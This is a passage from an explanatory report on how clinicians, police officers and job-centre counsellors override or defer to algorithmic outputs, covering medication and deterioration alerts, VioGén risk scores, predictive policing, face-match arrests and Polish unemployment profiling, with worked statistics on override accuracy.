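A trial that showed workers false scores about real children would be unethical, as De-Arteaga and colleagues note. An agency could instead use closed referrals whose outcomes are known, and randomly show staff the correct score, a wrong one or none. People may be less careful when no child is at risk, so the agency would also need evidence from live work. It could ask workers to record a decision before the score appears and another afterwards. If a worker decides to drop a referral, sees a score of 19, still drops it and gives a reason, the agency would know that she had considered the score and rejected it.

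The agency would then have to find out whether the caseworker was right, preferably from hospital records. Serious injuries are rare, so a single county might need to collect years of data or pool its results with other counties. Because an investigation can prevent the harm that would have shown it was needed, the agency could not grade each decision separately and would have to compare randomly chosen groups. It could also randomize whether dropping a high-risk referral requires a supervisor's approval, which would show whether the extra check stops more bad overrides than good ones.

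## Why clinicians override most alerts, and how often they are right

Clinicians override software far more often than the hotline staff in Allegheny County, who declined to investigate about a fifth of the children under the high-risk default. Most of the hospital evidence concerns medication alerts, which warn a prescriber about an allergy, a risky dose or a harmful interaction between two drugs. Researchers can estimate override precision for these alerts by reviewing patient charts, but they can rarely estimate it in a job centre or police station.

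### How a medication alert works

The kidneys remove many drugs from the body, so an ordinary dose can build up to a harmful level in a patient whose kidneys are weak. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, studied alerts about this danger at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Boston teaching hospitals. When a clinician orders a drug, the software estimates how quickly the patient's kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product in the blood. It uses the Cockcroft-Gault equation, which for a man is:

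clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

An 80-year-old man who weighs 70 kg, with a creatinine level of 1.5 mg/dL, has a creatinine clearance of (60 × 70) / (72 × 1.5) ≈ 39 mL per minute. The software treats anything below 50 as kidney insufficiency, so it adjusts the suggested dose or frequency and may link to alternative drugs. If his creatinine is 1.1 a month later, his clearance rises to 53 and the same order produces no alert.

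In Boston, a prescriber who overrode an alert chose a reason from a list, such as "patient has tolerated this drug in the past". Other designs require less or more effort to override. A passive alert is a line of text beside the order, and the prescriber can carry on. A pop-up blocks the screen until the prescriber clicks. A hard stop blocks the order itself, and the prescriber may have to persuade a pharmacist to release it.

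In a 2010 trial, Strom and colleagues tested a nearly hard-stop alert for a dangerous combination of the blood thinner warfarin and an antibiotic. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the group without the hard stop. But the trial ended early because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed.

### What the 2020 review found

In the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. The share of overrides judged appropriate varied more, from 29.4% to 100%. Even within a single type of alert, that share varied by more than 35 percentage points.

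| Alert about | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46%–95% | 63.4%–100% |
| Two drugs that interact | 56.3%–95.6% | 0%–95% |
| Dose | 82%–96.8% | 43.9%–88.8% |
| Older patients | 2.1%–87.1% | 14.3%–57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4%–97.1% | 27%–87.5% |

The last range should be wider still, since the review also lists a study in which only 12% of kidney-related overrides were appropriate.

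Differences between doctors probably explain only part of this spread. In two studies of intensive care units, clinicians overrode roughly 87% and 92% of drug-interaction alerts, but reviewers judged none of the overrides appropriate in the first study and 82% appropriate in the second. Each research team wrote its own criteria, so one team may accept a reason that another would reject. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely with each other, but their standard could still differ from that of another study.

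Clinicians most often justified overrides by saying that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. These reasons can be sound, but they are also easy to click without thinking. Poly and colleagues report that all five studies that looked for harm found more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides.

### Irrelevant alerts in Seoul, ignored warnings in Boston

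Irrelevant alerts mostly explained the high override rate at an emergency department in Seoul. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 passive alerts against patients' records. Only 28 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The software applied fixed rules regardless of the patient's condition. Doctors overrode 355 of the alerts, and the reviewers judged 340 of those overrides (about 96%) justified.

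A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have been right 93% of the time, so that result alone doesn't show skill. The doctors did somewhat better. They heeded 13 of the 28 relevant alerts and at most 14 of the 354 irrelevant ones, so they could tell the two apart to some degree, but they still missed more than half of the relevant alerts.

These figures cover only some of the department's alerts, because Park and colleagues drew the sample from 20 frequently overridden alerts and left out drug interactions. The reviewers also often disagreed at first about whether a doctor had responded well. The software's logs listed 182 of the 382 alerts as heeded, but according to the records, in at least 155 of those cases the doctor had deleted the order and then entered it again within 48 hours. If these cases count as overrides, studies that rely on logs alone may understate how often doctors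 override alerts.

By contrast, doctors overrode 78.2% of the Boston kidney alerts mentioned earlier, and reviewers judged only 29.4% of the overrides they sampled appropriate (85 of 289). Most of those 85 involved a temporary dip in kidney function or a borderline value, as with the 80-year-old man. Only 2 of 43 overrides for new prescriptions were appropriate, compared with 72 of 201 for renewals. Some of the doctors may have been right before the rules changed, though. Nearly half of the overrides involved the diabetes drug metformin, and the US Food and Drug Administration relaxed its kidney limits for that drug in 2016.

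Overriding alerts was much easier to justify in Seoul than in Boston. In Seoul, with 340 justified overrides and 15 unjustified ones, overriding did more good than harm unless ignoring a relevant warning was about 23 times as bad as obeying an irrelevant one. In Boston, with 85 justified and 204 unjustified, overriding helped only if ignoring a relevant warning was less than half as bad as obeying an irrelevant one, which is hard to believe when the drug can poison the patient.

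### Alert fatigue and the effect of fewer alerts

Doctors in the Seoul sample had to read about 14 alerts to find one that mattered, so alert fatigue is a likely reason they missed relevant warnings. If so, the remedy is to improve the alerts, since telling doctors to pay more attention would not reduce the number of irrelevant ones.

Fatigue is a less convincing explanation in Boston. The 40 prescribers who received more than 20 kidney alerts over three years overrode 90.5% of them, compared with 70% for everyone else. In the same period, the system produced 197,288 medication alerts of all types for 1,718 prescribers, or about 38 per person per year. Some people received far more than the average, but the kidney alerts alone can't have tired many of them. Those 40 prescribers may have had more long-standing patients who seemed fine on their usual drugs.

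The hospitals had already removed the least important kidney alerts, those for mild insufficiency. Prescribers still overrode most of the remaining ones, usually without good reason, so removing minor alerts was not enough to prevent unjustified overrides.

Tiering, which reserves the most disruptive alerts for the most serious dangers, has a better record. Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals in 2009 that used the same list of drug interactions. Clinicians accepted all of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the one without. The first figure is weak evidence for tiering because clinicians could not override those alerts. They could dismiss moderately severe alerts at both hospitals, and they accepted 29% of them with tiers and 10% without. Other differences between the hospitals could explain part of that gap, but it fits the idea that people read interruptions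 more carefully when they are rare.

### Alerts that predict sepsis and decline

Newer alerts use machine learning to predict that a patient is about to get worse. They can appear when no one has entered an order, and a clinician can override one just by not going to the bedside.

Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, can damage organs within hours, so many of these tools are meant to get antibiotics to patients sooner. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review from August 2026, describes two randomized trials. In the first, with 598 emergency patients, a flag in the record and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In the second, at a Thai hospital where staff were already quick, the median fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. The two studies that reported fewer deaths were not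 randomized.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that later evaluations found a widely used sepsis model from Epic Systems, a medical records company, to be substantially less accurate than its marketing suggested. Epic says that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes and that it has since released an improved version.

Comparisons between alerts that staff acted on and alerts they ignored are unreliable. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* followed 2,906 patients whose alerts prompted an optional review. Clinicians reassessed or treated 48.4% of them within 24 hours. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of that group and 2.07% of the others, or roughly 15 patients against 31. However, the clinicians chose whom to review and may have passed over patients who were already dying. The ignored alerts might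 also include patients whose hearts stopped soon after the alert, before anyone could reach them.

The best recent evidence comes from a trial that avoids this problem by assigning the alert at random. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, tested a warning score in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. According to NEJM Clinician, in-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the score and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The score draws on nurses' documentation, so it can pick up a nurse's concern as well as a bad blood pressure reading, and pass that frontline judgement on to the rest of the team.

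### When the alert calls the response team

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, made its most serious alerts harder for ward staff to ignore by sending those alerts to rapid response teams, critical care staff who come to the bedside when a patient is getting worse. Nahass, Hanna and colleagues evaluated the system in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2026, and Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* summarizes the results.

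The hospitals used the Epic Deterioration Index, a commercial model that recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. According to Becker's Hospital Review, leaders decided to alert the response team instead of the attending doctor or the bedside nurse, and added three tiers after finding the alerts too sensitive. A score above 60 sends a message to the team's phones. The software sends nothing if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a response call or sepsis alert in the previous six hours (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*).

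The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. After the rollout, deaths among them fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the share of stays with a response-team activation rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. More than 60% of high-risk stays had no activation after the rollout. The exceptions explain some of these, and in others the team presumably checked the record and saw no need to come. If so, the power to override the alert moved from the ward to the response team.

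How much of the fall in deaths the alerts caused is uncertain. The study compared patients before and after the rollout, with no randomly chosen hospitals left without it, so any other improvement over those years could look like an effect of the alerts. From the raw figures, the odds of death (deaths divided by survivals) fell by:

1 − (0.186 / 0.814) / (0.231 / 0.769) ≈ 24%

After adjustment for patients' risk, the fall was 18%, so the later patients seem to have been somewhat less ill to begin with. Adjustment can correct only for differences the hospitals recorded.

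The size of the effect is another reason for caution. For every 100 high-risk stays, there were about 12 more activations and 4.5 fewer deaths. If the extra activations explained the whole fall, more than one in three of them would have saved a life, which seems too many. The response teams may also have reached other patients sooner. The hospitals also changed more than the alerts. The researchers give some of the credit to staff education and greater awareness, and an executive told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that the project had shown a need to organize the response teams. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, calls the result an association, which is more accurate than Pennic's statement that the study "proved" the benefit.

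*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) evaluated the same index with a stronger design. It compared patients just above and just below the score that triggers the alert, on four wards of one hospital. These patients should be almost equally ill, so a sudden difference between them probably comes from the alert, which prompted nurses and doctors to work through the case together. The alert was associated with a 10.4-point drop in a combined measure of response-team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests.

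That measure counts a response-team call as a bad outcome, whereas the New Jersey hospitals saw more calls as a way to save lives. Deaths are a better test, because a ward can make fewer calls either by treating problems early or by neglecting its patients. An older study discussed in *Effects of a Rapid Response System Driven by Real-time Automated Clinical Alerts* found no apparent advantage in adding automated alerts to an existing response team, and many of the alerts fired when the patient may not have been getting worse.

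### What nurses and doctors may do with an alert

A medication alert usually reaches someone who can dismiss it, and a doctor can do so with a click and a stock reason. A deterioration alert often reaches a nurse, who may have to act on it. A training handout from the Society of Teachers of Family Medicine shows messages about a patient with a 1 in 5 chance of needing intensive care or a response team within 6 to 18 hours. The nurse and the treating team each have to contact the other, but the nurse must document who took part and how they responded. At those odds, the nurse completes this documentation for about four patients who stay stable for every one who gets worse.

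There is little evidence that nurses' overrides are worse than physicians'. In the Boston study, reviewers approved 32.9% of overrides by physicians and 22.1% of those by nurse practitioners, who have advanced training and can prescribe. The gap of about 11 points has a margin of error of nearly 12, and the figures come from only 21 physicians and nine nurse practitioners. For metformin, the most common drug, the rates were close, at 32% and 30%.

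Advisory Board (2024) describes a survey in which 40% of nurses at facilities that use predictive scores said they could not modify the scores to reflect their own judgement. The union National Nurses United, a critic of AI in hospitals, ran the survey, so the respondents may not be typical. Nurses who can't edit a score may still be free to disregard it. The American Nurses Association wants nurses to be the final authority in all care decisions, according to HIT Consultant. That would be hard to apply when a doctor accepts an output and the nurse rejects it, since both are responsible for the patient.

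Wells and Park (2026) look beyond clinical alerts in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that AI firms are gaining power over nursing work. Their inventory of tools draws on focus groups with nurses, industry and news sources, and feedback from a workshop. The report opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose shift combines the experiences of real ones. She spends a week looking for someone who can override the software that scheduled her, and a remote "virtual nurse" interrupts her visit to one patient to send her to another.

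Susan is a composite character, so her day can't show how common such problems are, and focus groups may attract nurses with complaints. But her day includes outputs that the override studies leave out. Researchers can count the drug alerts that doctors ignore because each one leaves a record, but when a nurse can't find anyone to change her shift, there is no override to count and the log may look like agreement. Wells and Park also argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for errors. A nurse in that position has reason to follow the output even when she doubts it.

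### Who can switch a tool off

Overriding one alert leaves the tool running for every other patient, so hospitals also need a way to shut it down. Parkview Health and other health systems now design the shutdown procedure before a tool launches, according to *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026).

Hospitals tend to make decisions about whole AI tools well above ward level. At UCI Health in California, a governance committee includes the chief medical officer, the chief nursing executive, lawyers and compliance officers, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Who gets to say, ‘yes,’ to AI at UCI Health?*. Valley Health System in New Jersey leaves more to clinicians. Its task force assesses a product's risks and makes recommendations, but clinicians keep their independent authority to decide which products suit their patients, an executive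 says in the same publication's *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?*. These are executives' descriptions of their own policies, and they don't show how quickly anyone would act on a nurse's complaint overnight.

Shutting down a tool also gets harder once people rely on it. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems can’t easily ‘turn off’ gen AI after production*, an executive at UC Health in Cincinnati contrasted hospital software with a personal chatbot, which a dissatisfied user can stop using. If a hospital turns off a deterioration alert without telling its response teams, they may take the lack of alerts to mean that no patient is getting worse. To shut the tool down safely, the hospital has to tell everyone who expects the alerts and have enough staff to go back to checking patients without them.

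## What police do with predictions, risk scores and face matches

Police officers have often ignored software that predicts where crimes will happen. Spanish officers have kept most of the risk scores that VioGén produces for victims of domestic violence, and some American detectives have arrested people on little more than a face match. All of these officers had formal authority to disagree with the output, though the Spanish officers could only raise a score, and the consequences of ignoring the output differed greatly.

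### Patrol predictions

PredPol, an American product later renamed Geolitica, divided a city into boxes of about 150 by 150 metres and listed the riskiest ones for each shift. Officers were supposed to patrol them between calls. The software used only the type, place and time of past crimes, and it borrowed its method from earthquake science. A burglary makes another one nearby more likely for a while, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. In the published version of the model, the daily rate of crime in a box is:

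rate = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here μ is the box's long-run rate, θ is the average number of follow-up crimes that each crime sets off, and ω controls how fast the effect fades. Suppose μ is 0.02 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. A burglary yesterday adds 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.018, which nearly doubles the rate to 0.038. After a month it adds only 0.001.

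Even at the doubled rate, the box has no burglary on about 96 days in 100, so an officer who goes there usually sees an ordinary street. She can't tell from the visit whether her patrol deterred a burglar or made no difference.

The most favourable evidence comes from Los Angeles, where Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) randomly varied whether officers got boxes from the software or from a crime analyst. At average patrol times, patrols in the software's boxes reduced crime by 7.4%, while patrols in the analyst's boxes had no clear effect. Several of the researchers had a financial interest in PredPol. In Shreveport, Louisiana, Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood (2014) tested a tool the police department had built. They found no significant fall in property crime, perhaps partly because commanders didn't keep up the planned patrols.

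In Plainfield, New Jersey, the journalists Sankin and Mattu (2023) compared 23,631 of Geolitica's predictions with reported crimes, and fewer than 100 matched. Patrols that responded to the predictions and prevented crimes would also lower the number of matches, but a police captain told the journalists that the department had hardly used the predictions. In *Algorithmic policing*, Marciniak (2022) cites research in which analysts largely abandoned automated predictions because their managers expected an explanation of why an area needed attention.

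Kent Police, the first British force to try the technology, cancelled its PredPol contract because it was "challenging" to show that crime had fallen (Wilding and Burgess, *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*). Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and its police chief cited the pandemic's effect on the budget.

### Chicago's list of people

Chicago's police tried to predict who would be involved in a shooting. The first version of their Strategic Subject List, tested in 2013, ranked people largely by how often police had arrested them alongside someone who later became a homicide victim, or alongside an associate of such a person.

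Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions Put into Practice*, followed the 426 people on the pilot list. People on the list were no less likely to become shooting victims than similar people who weren't on it, but police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. Commanders had received the names with little direction on how to use them. The researchers suspected that officers had used the list to find suspects after a shooting, although its purpose was to prevent shootings.

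Three of the 426 people on the list were among the city's 405 homicide victims over the following year. That is about 47 times as many as would be expected among 426 randomly chosen residents, so the list did identify people in unusual danger. But it missed the other 402 victims, and an officer who visited everyone on it would have reached only three people who were killed that year.

The department later scored hundreds of thousands of people, then stopped using the scores in November 2019. Two months later the city's inspector general reported that the scores were unreliable and officers had not been properly trained to use them. Arrests that never led to a conviction could also count against people. Marciniak lists five systems of this type, from Chicago, Durham, London, Los Angeles and New Orleans, and only London's was still in use by 2022. The police there scrapped it in 2024.

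### How VioGén scores a case

Chicago police officers could decide what to do about each person on the city's list. In Spain, a VioGén score determines what the police must do for a woman who reports domestic violence, and they must have the score before she leaves the station.

In the Viogén system, an officer interviews a woman who has reported abuse, checks other sources and answers 35 questions about matters such as weapons, controlling behaviour and money problems. The software gives each answer a preset weight and adds up the weights, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, a summary of an outside audit. If a weapon counted for 3 points and jealousy for 1, a frightened woman who mentioned the jealousy but not the weapon would score 1 instead of 4, and nothing on the screen would show that anything was missing. In The New York Times' *An Algorithm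 Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (2024), one woman said she repeatedly got low scores because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell officers everything.

Since 2019 the software has also calculated the risk of a lethal attack. According to AlgorithmWatch, this can raise the risk level automatically and alert prosecutors and judges. The ministry's own researchers tested how well an earlier version ranked cases, using pairs in which one woman was attacked again and the other was not. The woman who was attacked again had the higher score in about 66% to 80% of pairs, depending on the test, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

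Women with low scores mainly get follow-up calls. Higher scores bring patrols near the home and monitoring of the aggressor, and an extreme score can bring round-the-clock protection.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

The finding that officers keep 95% of the scores dates back to at least 2014. Eticas (2024) took it from Zurita Bayona (2014), which Sánchez López (2019), in *La diligencia policial de valoración del riesgo de violencia de género*, identifies as a doctoral thesis. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* reports that the audit relied on limited data. In 2024, The New York Times attributed the figure to officials. Unless those officials had newer data, it describes what officers did before the lethality calculation existed.

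The acceptance rate also overstates how often officers agree with the scores. Officers may raise a score but not lower it, as Martinez, Garcia and colleagues confirm in a research poster on the system. An officer who thinks a score is too high has to leave it, and this is recorded as acceptance. If officers wanted to raise 5 scores in every 100 and lower 10, the acceptance rate would be 95%, even though they agreed with only 85% of the scores.

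Like the count from the Polish job centres, the figure leaves out any influence officers have on the score through the answers they enter. Under the current rules, they may complete the questionnaire as often as necessary for up to 72 hours before it becomes final. Marciniak cites studies from other countries in which staff used their discretion in answering to get scores that matched their own judgement.

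### The women whom the score missed

The New York Times also examined reports by a Spanish judicial agency, published between 2010 and 2022, that gave the risk scores of 98 women who were later killed. VioGén had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk.

That is 56% of the women, which sounds as if the score were useless. But in 2024 about 83% of all active cases had a rating in that range. If the same share held in earlier years, women with higher scores were killed at several times the rate of the others:

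(43/98 ÷ 0.17) / (55/98 ÷ 0.83) ≈ 3.8

The comparison is rough and may understate how well the score works, because women with higher scores got more protection. The ministry objected that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner. The score separates more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones, but more than half of the killings in the sample were in the group that police protected least.

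About 0.03% of the women who reported violence were later killed, so an individual officer could leave every low risk score unchanged for years without one of those women being killed. Repeat attacks are much more common. According to the ministry, they affected about 14% of women rated low risk and 8% of those rated negligible.

In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman reported that her husband had punched and choked her. Police interviewed her for about five hours, and VioGén rated her risk negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's clean record. The judge could have corrected the police assessment but relied on it instead. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess her risk adequately.

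### Why raising a score is costly

A police commander in Seville told The New York Times that about 20 new cases arrive every day and that protecting every victim would be impossible. If officers there raised one score a day and each woman kept the extra protection for a month, the unit would have about 30 more women under extra protection at any time, with the same staff. A police union says that in some places one officer already works with more than 100 victims.

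Most raised scores would also look unnecessary in hindsight. Martinez and colleagues report about 11,000 cases with the special warning of lethal danger, compared with roughly 16 killings a year of women who had reported their abuser. An officer who raises a score commits colleagues to work that will almost never turn out to have prevented a killing. If she keeps the score, she can point to the official result.

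Eticas makes the stronger claim that the system assigns only as many extreme scores as the government can afford. Under the ministry's rules, the cut-offs don't change as the system runs, which seems to rule out day-to-day rationing. Officials could still have considered budgets when they set the cut-offs, and the ministry has not disclosed the exact formula.

### What VioGén-2 changed

Spain introduced VioGén-2 in October 2024, and a new protocol took effect in mid-2025 (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, 2025). Under the instruction behind the protocol (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025), the officer makes the final decision, whether or not she agrees with the software. However, a later clause lets her only raise the risk level, and only because of signs that the questionnaire doesn't cover. This resembles Meehl's broken-leg case, except that she doesn't need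 to be certain.

The protocol also abolished the negligible level because some women rated negligible later suffered serious attacks. Such cases now start at low. This removes a misleading label but does not by itself move anyone into the levels that bring patrols. *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026) reported that Madrid's regional government asked for an urgent review in October 2026 because only 1% of active cases had a high or extreme rating.

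VioGén-2 does not learn from its results, so if officers kept raising scores for the same reason, someone at the ministry would have to notice and change the questionnaire. The ministry is now preparing new risk factors after studying dozens of killings and attempted killings, according to *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026). The new factors include digital harassment and economic control, according to *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (RTVE, 2026).

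Software faults are harder for outsiders to see. *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Spain's transparency council gave the ministry ten days to hand over its records of technical incidents in both versions.

### British scores for offenders

British forces have mostly used risk scores to decide which known offenders deserve attention. Marciniak interviewed seven officers at an English force that multiplies a person's predicted risk of reoffending by the harm of past offences. The officers checked the files behind a high score and sometimes rejected it. One woman's score had risen because police had arrested her and more than 20 others in a murder inquiry, although they never charged her. A chief inspector's team took her off its list.

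The same officer also worried about the opposite mistake, failing to act on a high score and being asked after a serious crime, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?" This gave officers a reason to look at the scores even when they lacked the staff to act on them. The seven were among the software's keenest users, so their colleagues may have checked the scores less often or ignored more of them.

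*Independent Report on the West Midlands Police RFSDi Harm Score* (Babuta, 2022) evaluated a trial of the score in two offender management units. None of the nine constables and sergeants who answered a survey found the score useful or used it regularly. Both inspectors who answered found it useful, but they had been more closely involved in developing it.

One constable found 900 people with high scores in a single area, far too many to review. Some people with high scores were already in prison. Some people officers considered dangerous were missing because the software left out suspects who had not been charged and people known only to other forces. A sergeant said an hour of online training left him as confused as before. Nobody tested whether the officers were right about the errors, and the survey was very small. Babuta concluded there was not enough evidence to use the system more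 widely.

Wilding and Burgess found that Avon and Somerset Police had built at least 23 models. Two scored children's risk of exploitation, and council staff in Bristol could see the scores. When the police stopped using the council's data, the scores got visibly worse. For instance, recent victims of sexual offences ranked below burglars. One worker had methodically checked the 30 names on a list but largely gave up because it took so much time. The council had stopped using both models by June 2023, and reviewers could not find the code that would have explained what went wrong.

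The force's offender app has a different weakness. In its latest audit it identified only one in three of the people who went on to offend, though three in four of the people it flagged did offend. At those rates, if 300 people will offend, the app flags 100 of them and about 33 people who will not. An officer who checks only the flagged names will think the app works well, because the 200 people it missed are not on the list.

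### Face matches and wrongful arrests

Facial recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database and ranks the most similar faces. If one person in a million looks enough like the suspect to produce a strong match, a database of 10 million people will contain about ten lookalikes, even if the culprit is not in it. Many police policies therefore treat a match only as a lead.

Officers don't always follow those policies. *Arrested by AI*, a Washington Post investigation (MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer, 2025), examined 23 American police departments with detailed records. Fifteen had arrested people after a face match without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own rules. In one report, police called an unconfirmed result a "100% match". The reporters also reviewed eight known wrongful arrests and found that basic checks, such as comparing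 tattoos or verifying an alibi, could have cleared most of the people before they were arrested.

These findings can't show how often detectives trust a match. A detective who rejects a match moves on to another lead, which rarely leaves a public record, whereas a wrongful arrest can lead to a lawsuit.

The lawsuit over the Detroit arrest that Green discusses shows how a face match can seem confirmed. The software had ranked an old licence photo of Robert Williams ninth among its candidates. A detective put the photo in a lineup and showed the lineup to a security contractor, who had watched the shop's video but had not witnessed the theft. She picked Williams, and police arrested him in January 2020.

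The lineup in Robert Williams's case added very little evidence. The software had selected him because he resembled the man in the video, so anyone comparing him with the video was likely to see the same resemblance. Even an eyewitness can make this mistake. In April 2025 New York police arrested another man, Trevis Williams, after a face match and a lineup in which the victim picked him. He was about eight inches taller than the man she had described, and his phone's location data put him miles away, as The New York Times reported that August. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

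Under Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, police may not arrest someone based on a facial recognition match alone, or on a match followed by a lineup. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before they can put that person in a lineup. The city also agreed to train officers and to review its facial recognition cases back to 2017. Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, requires independently obtained evidence in addition to a match. Such a rule is weak if a lineup built around the match counts as independent evidence, because both wrongful arrests could then have met it.

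Under a strict rule, some guilty people will go free when a face match is the only lead. But a detective can look for phone records, fingerprints or a witness who knows the suspect, and such checks were often available in the known wrongful arrests.

### Why officers respond differently

The pattern follows what happens when an officer disregards the output.

| AI output | Cost of disregarding it | Who is likely to notice an error | Who tends to get the blame |
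|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol prediction | Almost none | Hardly anyone | Nobody in particular |
| VioGén score | More protection work if the officer raises it | The public, after a serious attack on a woman with a low score | The state, and sometimes the police |
| British offender score | Little, unless the person commits a serious crime | Officers who know the offender | Possibly the officer who ignored a high score |
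| Face match | The case may lose its only lead | The person arrested and a lawyer | The detective, while the city pays compensation |

How police respond to an output depends less on its type than on the duties attached to it. Chicago's list and VioGén both scored people, but only VioGén's scores automatically committed the police to specific protection. Accuracy also explains part of the pattern. Officers had good reason to ignore predictions that almost never came true, and Bristol's staff lost interest when their scores became less accurate. But accuracy can't explain the use of face matches, since Detroit's police used software that their own chief admitted was usually wrong. Detectives have more reason to act on a match, which offers a way to close a case, than patrol officers have to act on a prediction that gives them another task.

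The comparison is still loose because the forces differ in training, law and workload as well as software. Better records would help. If VioGén officers recorded their own risk level before seeing the score, as hotline workers could, the ministry would learn how often officers think a score is too high without having to let them lower it.

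## Whether targets, blame and workload outweigh the right to override

Extra work and blame discourage police officers from disregarding software. Office workers face both too, and managers partly control them through caseloads, bonuses and the records they keep on staff. In Poland's job centres, a well-documented example, many counsellors disliked the software and could change its results but almost never did.

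### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

From May 2014 to June 2019, Polish job centres used software to estimate each unemployed person's "employment potential". It scored 24 answers, eight from the office's records and 16 that a counsellor entered during an interview. The total put the person in one of three profiles. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help, while those in the third, about a third of the unemployed, could get hardly any. As Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out, nobody had a right to appeal against a profile, so a person's main protection against a mistake was the counsellor's power to change it.

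*Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020) reports a 2016 ministry survey of 327 job centres, in which 44.6% said that profiling did not help them direct support better and 54.1% found it too rigid. Almost 88% thought that the law attached the wrong kinds of help to the profiles. These complaints were more about the policy than about wrong scores, but a counsellor could have avoided either problem by changing the profile.

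Even so, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) report in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* that about half of the counsellors never changed a profile in the first half-year, and that at 32% of job centres nobody changed any. Changes probably became more common later but stayed below 4% of profiles.

The job centres without any changes are revealing. At the national rate of about 0.6%, an office that profiled 1,000 people would have made about six changes, and the chance of its making none would be tiny:

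0.994^1000 ≈ 0.2%

Luck can't explain why a third of offices made no changes. Perhaps their managers discouraged changes, as some local managers did, or perhaps a small number of counsellors made most of the country's changes and happened to work in other offices.

In 2019 the same researchers surveyed one employee at each of 190 job centres and asked what they did when a profile seemed wrong. Only 18% always corrected it, and another 40% usually did. A third usually or always left it uncorrected, which is direct evidence that the right to override was weak in practice.

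Still, most respondents said that they corrected most of the profiles they doubted, which is hard to square with a correction rate below 4%. Suppose "usually" means three times in four and "usually not" means one time in four. The average respondent then corrected about 59% of doubtful profiles, so at most about 7% of profiles can have seemed doubtful:

0.04 / 0.59 ≈ 0.07

Some respondents may have remembered themselves as braver than they were. But counsellors may also have found most profiles acceptable, or chosen answers that would make the software produce the profile they wanted.

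### Why changing a profile was not worth the trouble

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study why counsellors were reluctant to override the tool. They found that this depended on context, including ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance, managers and working conditions. Counsellors also differed in how they saw their own responsibility and in how far they worked around the tool.

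The ministry could monitor counsellors by inspecting every logged change and its justification. Under its handbook, counsellors could change a profile if they sensed a mismatch between a claimant's attitude and answers. This rule made it easier to justify a change when a counsellor suspected a claimant of lying than when the counsellor thought the questionnaire had missed something that made it hard for the claimant to work.

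Counsellors also had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. By that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. A justification that took two minutes to type would have made an average interview nearly 40% longer. Such short interviews also made mistakes harder to notice, since a counsellor learns little about someone in five minutes.

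Job centres that got a larger share of their clients into work also received extra funds, which they could pay out as bonuses. According to Flaszyńska, staff often thought of the bonus as a fourteenth month's pay because salaries were low. One senior manager told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that an office could not help everyone and had to "pick raisins", meaning choose the people most likely to find work.

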